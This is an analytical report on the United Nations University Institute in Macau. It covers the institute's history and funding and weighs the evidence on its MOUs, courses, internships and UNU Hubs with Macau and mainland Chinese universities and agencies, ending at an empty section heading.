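# The United Nations University Institute in Macau and its partnerships with Macau and mainland Chinese universities and agencies

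## What the institute is and what its agreements commit partners to

The United Nations University Institute in Macau (UNU Macau) is a UN research and training institute that works on digital technology, artificial intelligence and sustainable development. It opened in 1992 in Macau, a small territory on the south coast of China. Portugal administered the territory until December 1999, when Macau became a Special Administrative Region (SAR) of China with its own government.

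The institute's partnerships with universities and public bodies in Macau and mainland China range from a single meeting to a university-hosted research centre. Anyone proposing a partnership or judging what one has achieved needs to know what kind of body the institute is and what each form of partnership commits the two sides to.

### Its place in the United Nations University

The parent body, the United Nations University (UNU), has its headquarters in Tokyo and runs 13 institutes in 12 countries. It resembles a think tank more than a university. It had 678 personnel at the end of 2025 and only 366 postgraduate students, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

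Each institute's statute and its agreement with the host country set out its mandate. The UNU Council adopts the statutes and approves the work programme and budget, according to its annual report (United Nations, 2025). The Council has 16 members. The UN Secretary-General and the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, jointly appoint 12 of them for six-year terms, and the other four sit by virtue of their office. The Rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, leads the whole UNU system. Each institute has a Director who runs its budget, research and operations, and Jingbo Huang is the Director in Macau. Each institute also has an advisory board, which advises on research themes, management, quality and fundraising.

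UNU Macau describes itself on its *About* page as the only UNU institute that focuses on the intersection of digital technologies and sustainable development. This is slightly overstated, because UNU has a unit for electronic government in Guimarães, Portugal, which grew out of the Macau institute. In October 2025 UNU also confirmed that it would open an Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Bologna, Italy, in 2026, with AI governance as its subject. A partner interested mainly in AI governance may therefore have a second UNU institute to consider.

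On its website, UNU Macau calls itself the only UN entity in the city. In a sponsorship brochure for its 2026 AI conference, it claims to be the only one in the whole Greater Bay Area, which comprises Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong province. The scarcity of UN entities nearby is probably a large part of the institute's appeal to local universities that want a link to the UN.

### Founders, funders and government ties

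Two scoping studies between 1987 and 1989 found that an institute for computing in developing countries could serve the UN and its member states. The UNU Council then decided to set up the International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST) in Macau. Jesus (2023), in the institute's thirtieth-anniversary booklet, gives 12 March 1991 as the founding date and July 1992 as the opening. UNU planned the official establishment with Macau's Portuguese Governor at the time. A Protocol governs the institute's operations. The Macao Foundation, a public body in Macau, describes itself as the institution that executes the Protocol.

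The institute was founded before Portugal handed Macau over to China, with money from both countries and the Macau government. *Beijing takes the software pearl in Macau's crown* (Bowen, 1999) lists all three as funders, and the institute lists them as its original supporters. Some of this support was an endowment, which UNU invests so that it can spend the income. Neither Bowen nor the institute states how much each funder contributed.

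Today UNU receives nothing from the UN's regular budget. It depends on recurring payments from host countries, income from its Endowment Fund, and grants for particular projects. In 2025 Macau contributed US$265,165, less than one per cent of the US$39.8 million UNU received. The central government in Beijing is not on that year's list of contributors. Portugal gave US$1,459,944, which may well go to the unit it hosts in Guimarães, but UNU does not break the list down by institute.

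The Macau figure probably understates what the founders and the host provide. UNU counts endowment income separately from the year's contributions, and that income made up 27.3 per cent of the 2024–2025 budget. Founding capital can therefore earn income for decades without that income being listed under the donor's name. The institute also has the use of Casa Silva Mendes, a heritage house from 1905, and in 2020 UNU Macau thanked the Macao Government for "generously hosting us". United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2026) has a separate programme and budget for the Macau institute, and a prospective partner can look there first to see what the institute can afford.

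All this suggests a close tie to the Macau government, a looser one to Beijing, and a mostly historical one to Lisbon. When UNU Macau released its annual report for 2025, it credited the support of "the host country" and the Macao SAR Government. Local institutions also advise the institute. The rector of the University of Macau, Yonghua Song, joined its advisory board, according to UNU Macau's *Rector of University of Macau Joins UNU Institute in Macau Advisory Board*.

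The board only advises. Formal control lies with the UNU Council, which has only one Chinese national, Rongping Mu, among its current appointed members. The institute calls itself a neutral body that exercises academic freedom, and UNU's rules are consistent with that. Still, an institute that relies on a government for hosting and part of its income has some reason to avoid offending it. This is relevant when reading the institute's work on Chinese technology policy, but it is an inference from the funding. Neither UNU nor the institute reports any interference, though their own publications would be unlikely to mention it.

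### From software to artificial intelligence

The first director, the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner, built the institute around formal methods, which use mathematics to reduce errors in software. Training began with two weeks of lectures by staff at a university, first in China and later in Vietnam, India, the Philippines and elsewhere. Staff then nominated two to four participants for fellowships in Macau, which usually lasted 12 to 18 months. Fellows did research or built working systems.

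In 2004 the institute turned to electronic government with a project called e-Macao, and over ten years it trained hundreds of people in the subject. That work moved to Portugal in 2014, and the decision to reconstitute the rest of the institute came the same year. Under a new director, Michael Best, the institute took up peacekeeping technology, gender and local data. According to Wikipedia's *United Nations University Institute in Macau*, it also became the Institute on Computing and Society for a time before it took its present name. It still uses its old name, "International Institute for Software Technology", as its formal title, and some of its announcements use only that name.

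The institute's current subjects include responsible AI, gender and technology, digital health, and participatory modelling, in which people affected by a policy help to model it. In 2024 it held an AI conference and launched the UNU Global AI Network, which had grown to 124 member institutions in 36 countries by the time of the institute's 2025 annual report. The institute names developing countries as the main focus of its training, much as it did in 1992. In its early years it produced code and trained engineers, but much of its work now consists of reports, short courses and meetings, whose effects are harder to trace.

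### Six forms of cooperation

The table lists the forms in order of commitment, but the order is only rough because a well-staffed course can require more from both sides than an idle research centre.

| Form | Who signs | What the parties promise | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy meeting | Nobody | At most, further talks | Little to pay for |
| General memorandum of understanding (MOU) | The institute's Director and an officer of the partner | Research, training or exchange, in broad terms | Usually left open |
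| Internship MOU | The institute and a university or one of its schools | Internships for the university's students | To settle case by case |
| Jointly run course | No standard signatory | Teaching for a particular group | To settle case by case |
| Co-hosted event | Varies with the organisers and sponsors | A programme, speakers and publicity | Sponsors, at least in part |
| UNU Hub | The UNU Rector and a senior officer of the university | Research, training and outreach | The university acts as host; other costs are unclear |

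Courtesy meetings don't commit the institute or its partners to anything. On 2 February 2026 a delegation from the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Macau visited Casa Silva Mendes, according to UNU Macau's *The United Nations University International Institute for Software Technology Hosts Delegation*. Ten days later UNU Macau reported a discussion with the new president of Macau University of Science and Technology about possible joint work. Such contacts sometimes lead to joint activities. In April 2025 UNU Macau announced closer ties with Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and by May 2026 the two had completed a training course for teachers.

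A general MOU is a signed statement of intent that usually commits neither side to spend money or deliver results, and its wording tends to be broad. For example, the MOU between UNU Macau and the University of Saint Joseph lists research projects, knowledge exchange, internships, "other activities of mutual interest" and capacity-building, the UN's term for training people and strengthening institutions so that they can do a task themselves.

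UNU Macau has an MOU with the University of Macau for training on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Huang signed for the institute, and the director of the university's Centre for Continuing Education signed for the other side. An agreement signed at that level commits only that centre, even if the headline names the whole university.

An internship MOU is narrower and easier to check, because one can count the students who come. In July and August 2026, UNU Macau announced three such MOUs, with East China University of Political Science and Law, China Foreign Affairs University, and a school of East China Normal University that works on AI and finance. The institute does not say in its summaries who pays for a student's travel and rent in Macau, and a university proposing one of these agreements should get those terms in writing.

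Courses require more, because someone has to provide teachers, a timetable and participants. They can still be short, and the institute's summer programme in August 2026 lasted four days. In the 1990s, according to Bowen, the institute itself offered fellowships to researchers, lecturers and software engineers from developing countries. The institute's summaries of the 2026 courses do not list fees or how costs were divided.

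The money is most visible in events. For its 2026 AI conference, the institute offered sponsors packages starting at US$10,000, US$20,000 and US$30,000. The most expensive included ten conference passes and two speaking slots in official sessions, the middle one included one official slot, and the cheapest included none, though its buyers could speak at a lunch or dinner instead. One session at the 2025 conference carried the name of the casino operator Galaxy Entertainment Group, according to Macau Post Daily's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2025 draws over 500 global participants*. Such sponsorship is common at conferences, but it means that a company's place on the programme is weak evidence that the organisers chose it for its expertise.

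The UNU Hub, the most formal arrangement, joins one or more UNU institutes with a university for research, training and outreach. UNU launched the first four hubs in 2024, in Canada, Germany, Sweden and the United States. By April 2026, China had one hub in Hong Kong and two on the mainland (Pastorin, 2026, *UNU Macau launches 2 hubs in Chinese mainland*).

A Hub agreement has more senior signatories than an MOU. According to AI Spectrum India's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, Rector Marwala signed the Establishment Agreement for the Beijing Hub with Bin Yang, Vice Chancellor of the Tsinghua University Council. A Hub can also take time to set up. UNU announced its partnership with East China Normal University in February 2025 and launched the Shanghai Hub more than a year later. The UNU Council's description of the scheme covers what Hubs do but not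 who finances them. A host university should probably expect to pay much of the cost.

### Four questions for judging a partnership

The form of an agreement shows what the parties intended. To find out what became of it, one has to ask four further questions:

1. Did both sides sign it?
2. Did anyone give it money and staff?
3. Did it deliver anything?
4. Did anyone outside the partnership use the result?

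Each needs different evidence. A dated announcement with named signatories is enough for the first. Evidence for the second would be a budget line, a post, or people on secondment, and for the third, a paper, a dataset, or a course with a date and a head count. The fourth is the hardest to show, but good evidence would be a ministry adopting a recommendation or another university taking over the course. UNU's yearly totals, such as 1,754 publications and 1,154 public events in 2025, help only with the third. The UNU Council acknowledges that poor timing, lack of trust and inaccessible findings often keep research from reaching policymakers.

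These questions have good answers for one of the institute's earliest projects, in which it worked with the Chinese railway ministry in the 1990s on software for dispatching trains. Four fellows on secondment from Beijing and Shanghai spent more than two years on it in Macau and produced executable code. The evidence that the software was used is weaker. Bjørner recalls that several of the institute's development projects ended in deployed software, and the Macao Foundation credits the institute with one of China's first computer-based railway scheduling solutions. Both sources are sympathetic to the institute, so confirmation from the railway itself would be stronger evidence.

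UNU Macau and City University of Macau signed an MOU on 28 May 2018. According to UNU Macau's *UNU Institute in Macau Signs a MOU with City University of Macau*, it would enable data science research through joint projects and short exchanges. The signing answers the first question but not the other three, because the projects had yet to begin and would need people, money and findings of their own. City University also housed the institute's staff at around that time, while Casa Silva Mendes was being refurbished, but this is not evidence that the data science research took place.

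## Joint work with Macau's universities and public bodies

The institute did some of its most substantial work with Macau partners long before signing its current agreements. In the 1990s it taught semester-long courses on Monday afternoons to University of Macau students. It also provided expertise that helped the Macao Foundation create the Virtual Library of Macao in 2000. Wu Zhiliang, the foundation's president, says in the booklet by Jesus that the library is still the largest online source of Macau publications. Wu is not a neutral judge of his own foundation's library, but a public website is easier to check than most of the institute's later work.

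The e-Macao project involved the institute much more deeply in local government. Officials rejected the initial concept within weeks, and Tomasz Janowski, who led the project, had to redesign it around what the agencies needed. The team spent six weeks interviewing managers and technical staff in 44 government agencies, then presented its findings to a conference of all the agency directors in 2005. Five other Macau institutions eventually took part, including the University of Macau and Macau University of Science and Technology. The project ended in 2006, but a follow-up programme had run another 22 projects by 2014. Government IT staff also took a seven-month course in which they built software prototypes.

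Janowski recalls that the contacts these staff made outlasted the programme. He led it, so an account from the agencies would be stronger evidence. Still, e-Macao had a client with its own needs, which is hard to find in most of the later agreements. Since Janowski's team left in 2014, the institute has built its local ties mainly through MOUs.

### University of Macau

The institute signed an MOU with the University of Macau's Centre for Continuing Education in 2021. UNU Macau presented it as a long-term partnership for training on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The University of Macau described it more broadly, as cooperation in professional training and exchange, and did not mention the SDGs. Neither side announced a budget, a number of courses or a target group.

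In January 2022, 19 undergraduates attended a five-day course on the University of Macau's campus, according to the university's *CCE collaborated with UNU-IIST to organize a training programme on International Leaders* (2022). The university's *CCE collaborated with UNU-IIST to organize 2nd intake of training course* (undated) describes the next round. This was probably in 2023, because the dates in the Chinese version run from Monday to Friday in that year. The university later reported that the partners had "once again" run a course in August 2025.

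| Dates | Students | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 17–21 January 2022 | 19 | Eight mainland institutions |
| 30 January–3 February, probably 2023 | 20 | Eleven mainland institutions and the University of London |
| 11–15 August 2025 | 25 | Mostly Harbin Engineering University, with a few from Harbin Institute of Technology and Gengdan Institute of Beijing University of Technology |

The partners may have run other rounds without reporting them. There is no sign of one after August 2025.

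The August 2025 course took place on the university's campus and at the institute. UNU Macau taught three sessions. One covered the SDGs and how to put them into practice, and another introduced datasets and tools for working on them. The third was a careers workshop, where staff explained how the UN recruits and held mock interviews. Other classes covered innovation and economic growth, and the role of international organisations in regional economies. At the end of the course, Serge Stinckwich, the institute's head of research, judged the students' presentations.

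The University of Macau credits the teaching to "senior professors and expert scholars from both institutions". This is a generous description of the institute's staff. UNU Macau names nine of its people, and three were researchers above assistant level. The other six were research assistants or worked in communications and administration. This is not necessarily a weakness, since administrative staff may well know UN recruitment best, but a university that sends students on such a course has reason to ask who will teach it.

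The agreement is local, but nearly all of its known students came from the mainland. The centre seems to have intended this from the start. When its director, Matthew Liu, signed the MOU, he spoke about closer educational ties and student exchanges between Macau and the mainland. The MOU provides for training in Macau but does not specify who the students should be.

According to the University of Macau's *CCE launched multiple ESG related courses in 2025*, the centre ran six courses on sustainability and corporate responsibility that year, including the August course. Three were study tours for visiting students, including some from Harbin Engineering University. Two others received money from the Macau government's continuing education programme, and one was for executives at local banks. The centre therefore appears to use the partnership with UNU Macau to attract visitors, and to reach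 local learners through other courses. A UN institute that mainland students can visit without leaving China is probably a good selling point for a study tour. Neither host has published what the students or their universities paid.

The course took place with staff from both sides, but its effects are much less clear. UNU Macau writes that participants gained the knowledge and tools to develop data-driven projects, but neither host reports any such project, or any student who went on to a UN internship or job. The best evidence of the course's value is that Gengdan Institute sent students to all three rounds and Sanda University in Shanghai sent students to the first two. Even so, the three rounds reached only 64 students in more than three years. If a Macau university wants its own students to benefit from a similar arrangement, it should write this into the agreement.

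### City University, Caritas and cyber resilience

The 2018 data science MOU with City University of Macau had senior backing. According to UNU Macau, the university's president, its director of academic affairs and the head of its data research centre all attended the signing. Michael Best, then the institute's director, gave a talk at the signing. UNU Macau's *News* page records that Best was leaving by August of that year, which may have caused the agreement to lose momentum. There is no record of a joint data science project or of the planned exchanges.

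City University later worked with the institute on a different subject, with Caritas Macau as the central partner. Caritas, a charity that provides social services, signed a five-year MOU with the institute on 21 July 2020, according to Macau Post Daily's *UNUMACAU and Caritas Macau partner to advance research & capacity building initiatives* (2020). The agreement covered community development, social innovation and cyber resilience, the ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from digital attacks and failures.

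This MOU had an advantage over most of the others because a funded project already existed. According to UNU Macau, Macau's Science and Technology Development Fund (FDCT) was funding "Smart City-zen Cyber Resilience", and Caritas was already taking part. UNU Macau and Caritas had also worked together on earlier research. In 2018 Mamello Thinyane, who led the cyber project, presented a paper on a digital tool for a homeless centre, according to UNU Macau's *UNU Institute in Macau Presented a Paper on ICT Tool* (2018). That may have been one of the earlier projects with Caritas, but this is a guess.

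Over 45 managers and directors of local non-governmental organisations attended the project's first workshop on 1 December 2020 (UNU Macau, 2020). The institute organised it with Caritas, the business faculties of City University and the University of Saint Joseph, and a local security company. *Enhancing the Cyber Resilience of Macau CSOs through Capacity Building* (Christine and Un, 2020) describes exercises in which participants assessed the risks to their own organisations. Participants also reviewed past incidents in Macau and the Cybersecurity Law of 2019, which did not count charities as operators of critical infrastructure, although vulnerable people depend on charities every day.

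The organisers planned further sessions in 2021 for IT staff and other employees. Jesus lists cyber resilience training for Macau's civil society groups among the highlights of 2021, so some of these sessions probably went ahead, though no attendance figure is available. Thinyane's stated goal was to train every civil society organisation in Macau, but the published figures are too limited to show how close the project came.

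The project also produced a study of local charities and community groups. Researchers surveyed and interviewed staff, who reported regular trouble with passwords, failing hardware, phishing and malicious software. Few of the organisations had any cybersecurity policy. According to UNU Macau's summary, the study recommends that the government offer these groups training and dedicated funding, and give them a say in cybersecurity policy.

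This is the most complete of the recent partnerships in Macau, with a signed agreement, outside money, a workshop with a known audience and a published study. However, there is no evidence that anyone acted on the findings. The library in the UN Innovation Network's *Civil Society Organizations' Cyber Resilience* lists the study, and Cybil Portal's *Caritas Macau*, an entry in a database of cybersecurity training projects, links the charity to the project. These listings make the work easier to find, but they don't show that it led to a government fund or a change in a charity's policy.

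The agreement expired in July 2025, and neither side appears to have announced a renewal. They may still cooperate without an agreement, as they did before 2020. Much of the partnership seems to have depended on Thinyane. The institute's director, Jingbo Huang, credited Thinyane with starting the earlier research, and Thinyane also attended the City University signing. A prospective partner may want to ask who would continue a project if its lead researcher left.

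### University of Saint Joseph

The University of Saint Joseph, a Catholic university, has one of the broadest MOUs with the institute, and the two have done a fair amount together. Besides the 2020 workshop, the university helped to organise a training session on AI policy for Portuguese-speaking countries in October 2025, according to the programme (UNU Macau, 2025). The other organiser was Forum Macao, which promotes cooperation between China and those countries. The session made sensible use of local strengths, since the university has Portuguese roots and the institute works on AI policy. Neither institution has reported how many officials attended or whether any country used the material.

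On 28 April 2026 the University of Saint Joseph's School of Education held a workshop on AI in teaching for language teachers from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an (University of Saint Joseph, *SED Hosts Teachers' Training on "AI in Education From Tools to Infrastructure"*, 2026). Iris Mak, who coordinates the school's postgraduate diploma in education, gave the main talk, and Ally Nyamawe of UNU Macau facilitated. Thirteen teachers from Northwestern Polytechnical were on a three-day course at UNU Macau that week, so the workshop was probably part of their visit.

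It is difficult to credit any of this to the MOU, because its signing date is unclear and the university's business faculty might have joined the 2020 workshop without it. The MOU covers research and internships, but neither UNU Macau nor the university has published a joint study or any figures on interns.

### Macau University of Science and Technology

UNU Macau has fewer documented ties with Macau University of Science and Technology. In February 2026 Huang led a delegation to meet the university's new president, Jian-Kang Zhu. They discussed digital transformation, training and possible research, and UNU Macau said afterwards that it looked forward to "identifying concrete avenues for partnership". The two sides signed nothing at the meeting and announced no project, and there is no known research agreement or joint paper between them.

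The university and the institute set up an earlier internship programme for students in the university's Faculty of Humanities and Arts. UNU Macau planned to place the first group in its communications team, where they would help promote the institute's research, and to send later students to other teams. The institute has not published how many students took part or whether the programme is still running.

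### Macao International Carbon Emission Exchange

UNU Macau's newest local agreement is a March 2026 MOU with the Macao International Carbon Emission Exchange, a market for carbon credits. Huang signed it with the exchange's general manager, Meng Meng, at a forum on carbon markets. According to UNU Macau, the two will research AI and climate action together, join each other's networks, and organise joint training and events. They have not announced a budget or timetable.

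An opportunity for joint training came within three months, when the exchange launched a three-day programme for carbon market professionals in June 2026. The University of Saint Joseph and two mainland exchanges, in Beijing and Shanghai, co-organised it, according to the university's *"International Carbon Market Talent Training Program 2026" opens in Macao* (2026). UNU Macau was not a co-organiser. The exchange may have settled the programme before it signed the MOU, so this is not a sign of failure. But the exchange can run such training without the institute, which will need to offer something the other partners lack.

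### What the public bodies contribute

FDCT and the Education and Youth Development Bureau both appear as supporters of the institute's work, but they gave different kinds of support. FDCT funded a research project, and its support covered both the 2020 workshop and the study of charities. The institute's announcements do not include the size of the grant, and there is no evidence that FDCT funds the institute in general.

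The education bureau's contribution is less clear. UNU Macau says the bureau gave "support" to the institute's AI Education Day on 25 October 2025, and that its acting deputy director, Carlos Roberto Xavier, attended the opening. The casino operator Wynn provided the venue. The institute has not specified whether the bureau gave money, helped to bring in schools or only lent its name.

The Macao Foundation made a smaller but clearer contribution to the same event, sponsoring a visit by business students (University of Saint Joseph, *USJ Students Participate in UNU-Macau AI Education Day*, 2025). Events like this may do more for Macau's own young people than the University of Macau course. The day included workshops for pupils from primary school upwards, and a youth competition that week had a special prize for local entries (Pastorin, *UNU Macau Milestone Series to be held Oct 23-25*, 2025).

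Local officials also attended the institute's spring reception in March 2026, where Huang said the institute wanted to work with more partners on projects for young people (Pastorin, 2026, *UNU Macau continues to foster youth innovation, training*). Their presence suggests goodwill, but it is much less involvement than in the e-Macao years, when 44 agencies opened their internal work to the institute's researchers.

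### Joint papers

Co-authored papers would be good evidence of research cooperation because they name the people who did the work. A few broad searches of arXiv, which hosts preprints mainly in science and computing, and PubMed, which indexes medical research, found no paper that UNU Macau staff wrote with colleagues at a Macau university. Some may still exist, because much of the institute's research on Macau is social science, which neither database covers well. The universities' own publication lists would be the next place to look.

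The institute has supported research about Macau without an evident university partner in the city. Yujia He of the University of Kentucky was a visiting fellow in July and August 2023 and had recently published a journal article on Macau's plans to become a "smart city", which drew on interviews there. *Towards Smart Cities as Innovation Systems* (He, 2023) reports that the government and local companies had built useful services, including a mobile payment network and a cloud computing centre, but that the organisations involved still struggled to complement one another. It recommends, among other things, that the government promote more knowledge sharing between universities and private researchers.

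## Research hubs, courses and internships with mainland universities

Since 2025, UNU Macau's most ambitious agreements have been with universities outside Macau. UNU now has hubs at Tsinghua University in Beijing, East China Normal University in Shanghai and Lingnan University in Hong Kong, and UNU Macau coordinates all three. In July 2026 it announced a fourth, at China Agricultural University in Beijing. It also offers internships and short courses to people from other mainland universities.

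### The Tsinghua hub

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) hosts the Tsinghua hub, which works on ethical and responsible AI. UNU announced the hub's launch on 7 April 2026. UNU's Rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, and Tsinghua's Bin Yang signed the founding agreement.

The partners had been preparing the hub for more than a year. UNU's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Forge Strategic Partnership* (2025) says an MOU of 24 February 2025 "will lead to" a hub. But I-AIIG's *UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala Delivers Lecture* (2025) says that Marwala and the institute's dean, Xue Lan, "jointly inaugurated" the hub that day. UNU still treated it as a future project at the time, so April 2026 is the fairer date from which to judge its output.

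Liang Zheng, a vice dean of I-AIIG, coordinates the hub with Jaimee Stuart, who was acting head of research at UNU Macau when the hub launched. Serge Stinckwich was still head of research in August 2025, so the post seems to have changed hands while the partners were planning the hub.

The hub has three pillars, according to UNU's launch announcement:

- **Research:** joint studies of AI risk monitoring, ethical evaluation and global governance frameworks, which the partners will publish in a book series that UNU runs with the publisher Springer.
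- **Education:** a planned dual master's degree and UNU internships, for students who want to work at the UN or other intergovernmental organisations.
- **Outreach:** international forums, discussions with groups outside government, and contributions to the UNU Global AI Network.

The announcement contains no budget, no student numbers and no starting date for the degree. The only resources it mentions are research and administrative facilities on Tsinghua's campus.

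So far the hub has appeared mainly as a co-organiser of events. On 6 July 2026 I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance hosted a session in Geneva, and I-AIIG (2026) lists the hub among 18 partners. Twelve days later the hub was one of three organisers of a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. More than 300 people attended, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). But UNU and I-AIIG had already organised a forum together at the same conference in July 2025 (UNU Macau, 2025), so it is hard to tell whether the hub has added much to their cooperation beyond a new name.

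The research pillar has fewer visible results. At the Shanghai forum, speakers presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and a series of studies on how Chinese industries use AI. I-AIIG does not credit the hub with any of these, although the agent framework is close to the hub's own subject of risk monitoring and could easily be mistaken for joint work. In October 2026 the I-AIIG home page featured three reports, none of them presented as a joint study with UNU.

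There is also no sign that the dual master's has opened. Eight months is a short time to start a degree or publish a book, so this is not yet a failure. The Springer series only began in October 2025, with 22 proposed volumes (UNU Macau, 2025). A volume with editors from both institutions would be good evidence that the research pillar is working.

The internships may not be entirely new either, since Tsinghua had already signed an internship MOU with UNU Macau in November of an earlier year. Judging what the hub adds would require knowing how many Tsinghua students came under the old agreement and how many have come since.

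### The AI-Finance hub in Shanghai

The Shanghai hub also began with an MOU. UNU and East China Normal University signed it on 27 February 2025 (UNU, 2025), three days after the MOU with Tsinghua. Huang signed it with Yilei Shao, dean of the university's Shanghai AI-Finance School (SAIFS), according to the school. UNU announced the launches of the Shanghai and Beijing hubs on the same day.

UNU Macau's *United Nations University and East China Normal University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026) does not name anyone who signed a founding agreement. Such an agreement probably exists, but a university that wants to use this hub as a model should ask to see it.

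The hub plans to study financial risk, economic decision-making and policy simulations. It also intends to run training and summer schools, mainly for the Global South, and to publish in the same Springer series as the Tsinghua hub. The announced resources, which are more specific than those for the Tsinghua hub, are research space, high-performance servers and professional AI researchers. UNU Macau says that both sides support the hub but does not say which side pays for what.

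The most visible activity since the launch was a public conversation between Shao and Marwala at UNU's Tokyo headquarters on 5 June 2026. They discussed Shao's proposal for an "Intelligent Domestic Product", a counterpart to gross domestic product that would account for computing power, data and algorithms. According to SAIFS's *Recap: Prof. Yilei Shao & Rector Tshilidzi Marwala* (2026), they also discussed an "AI-OPEC", for which the UN would provide the platform.

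SAIFS (2026) introduced Shao as the hub's director in its notice of the event. But Shao had put forward these ideas in 2025, before the launch, and the conversation was part of a regular UNU series. The conversation shows that the hub's director has access to the Rector, which has some value to a university, but it isn't hub research. Neither UNU Macau nor the school appears to have announced a summer school or joint study from the hub.

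Staffing may be part of the reason. Shao is the hub's executive director, and Georgina Curto Rex, a senior researcher and team lead, coordinates both this hub and the Lingnan hub for UNU Macau. One person can probably keep two universities in touch with the institute, but supervising research at both would be much harder. In August 2026 UNU Macau was recruiting a "Senior Researcher – Team Lead", which could be an additional post or a replacement, so a prospective partner should ask who would be responsible for its hub.

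### The youth hub at China Agricultural University

The newest hub, the UNU Hub on Responsible and Inclusive AI for Global South Youth Empowerment (RISE-hub), is the least settled. UNU Macau and its partners announced it on 13 July 2026 at UN Headquarters in New York, at a side event of the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's main yearly meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals (UNU Macau, 2026).

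China Agricultural University will host the hub, with support from the social value arm of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The partners plan research, training, youth innovation activities and meetings from 2026 to 2030. UNU Macau and the university are also "preparing to develop" a joint online master's in AI and innovative technologies for young people in developing countries, which suggests that the course did not yet have a curriculum or applicants.

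UNU Macau's announcement doesn't mention a founding agreement, and there appears to be no public record of one, though the names of those who signed for the Tsinghua and Lingnan hubs are public. The partners may have signed one without publicity or since July. Until they confirm an agreement, the five-year period is better read as an intention than a commitment.

The partners have not published how much Tencent contributes, or whether it provides money, staff or technology. Its involvement may still be a strength, because it has worked with China Agricultural University on rural poverty for some time. Another university considering a corporate sponsor should find out what the sponsor expects in return, including whether students will have to use its products.

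Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications organised the New York event with UNU Macau. Rapid Sun, an undersecretary of state at the ministry, said countries such as Cambodia needed such platforms to carry out their AI strategies. Felipe Paullier, the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Youth Affairs, also welcomed the hub.

Having a government from the Global South as co-organiser is useful because the hub is meant to serve such countries, and many of UNU Macau's other agreements involve only Chinese institutions. But Cambodia did not publicly commit to sending students or using the hub's training. A first group of Cambodian students on the online master's would be much stronger evidence of demand.

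### What the Lingnan hub has produced

Lingnan University's hub on humanitarian technology is the oldest of the four. Marwala and the university's president, S. Joe Qin, signed the agreement, which UNU and Lingnan announced on 19 August 2025.

It is also the only one of the four with a known budget, which is over HK$8 million a year (about US$1 million), according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University partners with the United Nations University* (2025). This is nearly four times what Macau contributed to all of UNU in 2025. The article does not identify the source of the money. The budget has to support a design laboratory, so a hub that only does policy research would probably need less.

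Lingnan had specific projects from the start. One is a foldable, low-cost incubator that protects newborns on remote islands in the Philippines until medical staff arrive or the family can reach a hospital. Another, with the University of Toronto, is a rainwater collection system that records rainfall, water use and water quality so that islanders can manage their supply.

However, the incubator had already won a silver medal at an inventions festival before the hub opened. Albert Ko, who became the hub's first director, had also already founded Lingnan's master's degree in humanitarian technology. UNU Macau's *The United Nations University and Lingnan University Establish Asia’s First UNU Hub* (2025) presents this degree as part of the hub's teaching and says the partners would add joint degrees, short courses and scholarships for students from the Global South.

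In its early months, the hub consisted largely of work that Lingnan was doing anyway. This is a sensible way to begin, since a new centre with prototypes and teachers can start at once, but it makes UNU's contribution hard to measure. To show that the hub made a difference, Lingnan would have to point to something it could not have done alone, such as a field trial that another UNU institute arranged.

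Marwala unveiled the hub's plaque in Macau on 25 October 2025 with a Lingnan vice-president, Ernest Chan. According to Asia Research News' *UN Under-Secretary-General unveils Asia’s first UNU Hub at Lingnan University*, Ko told a session with six other universities, including Tsinghua, Tongji University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, how Lingnan had set up the hub. Tongji and Northwestern Polytechnical may therefore be interested in hubs of their own, although this is a guess.

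The accounts of the signing and the opening describe what the incubator and the water system are for, but not how many are in use. More than a year after the agreement, Lingnan should be able to say how many clinics have the incubator and how many scholarships it has awarded. It would be useful for any university negotiating a hub to ask Lingnan for these figures, because it has had the most time and the clearest funding.

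### Internship agreements

UNU Macau has internship MOUs with at least six mainland universities or their schools.

| Partner | Date |
|---|---|
| Fudan University | Signed 26 April 2023 |
| Tsinghua University | Signed in November, 2025 or earlier |
| Guangdong University of Foreign Studies | Signed 26 March 2025 |
| East China University of Political Science and Law | Signed June 2026 |
| Shanghai AI-Finance School, East China Normal University | Announced July 2026 |
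| China Foreign Affairs University | Announced August 2026 |

The agreements are very similar. Students will have "the opportunity" to intern at UNU Macau and learn about digital technology and sustainable development. None of the announcements includes a number of places, a length of stay, or any pay or allowance. UNU Macau's notices for Fudan, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI-Finance School refer to "eligible" students, so the institute presumably still selects its interns.

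UNU Macau probably has few internship places. In September 2026 it advertised for a single intern, to work on AI in higher education. It may fill other places through the MOUs without advertising them, but an institute of this size is unlikely to take large groups from six universities at once. An intern's account of working there, published in August 2026, shows that it does take interns. The number of interns from Fudan would be more useful to know, because that agreement is more than three years old. UNU Macau (2023) set no target when it announced the signing.

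The partners' interests differ more than their agreements do. China Foreign Affairs University is directly affiliated with the Chinese foreign ministry, as UNU Macau notes, and many of its students presumably want diplomatic careers, so a UN internship in a Chinese city would appeal to them. The arrangement also gives the institute another link to the ministry, whose Macau office sent a delegation in February 2026. East China University of Political Science and Law could offer law students to help with work on AI regulation, but UNU Macau has not announced any such project.

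Yan Xiangbin, president of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, led a delegation to UNU Macau in March 2025. The two sides discussed training, joint publications, and research on language engineering, the digital economy and the Greater Bay Area (UNU Macau, 2025). The university wanted more than internships, but they signed only the internship MOU, which was the easiest item to agree on because it required no research budget. There is no sign that the rest has followed.

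### Courses for mainland students and teachers

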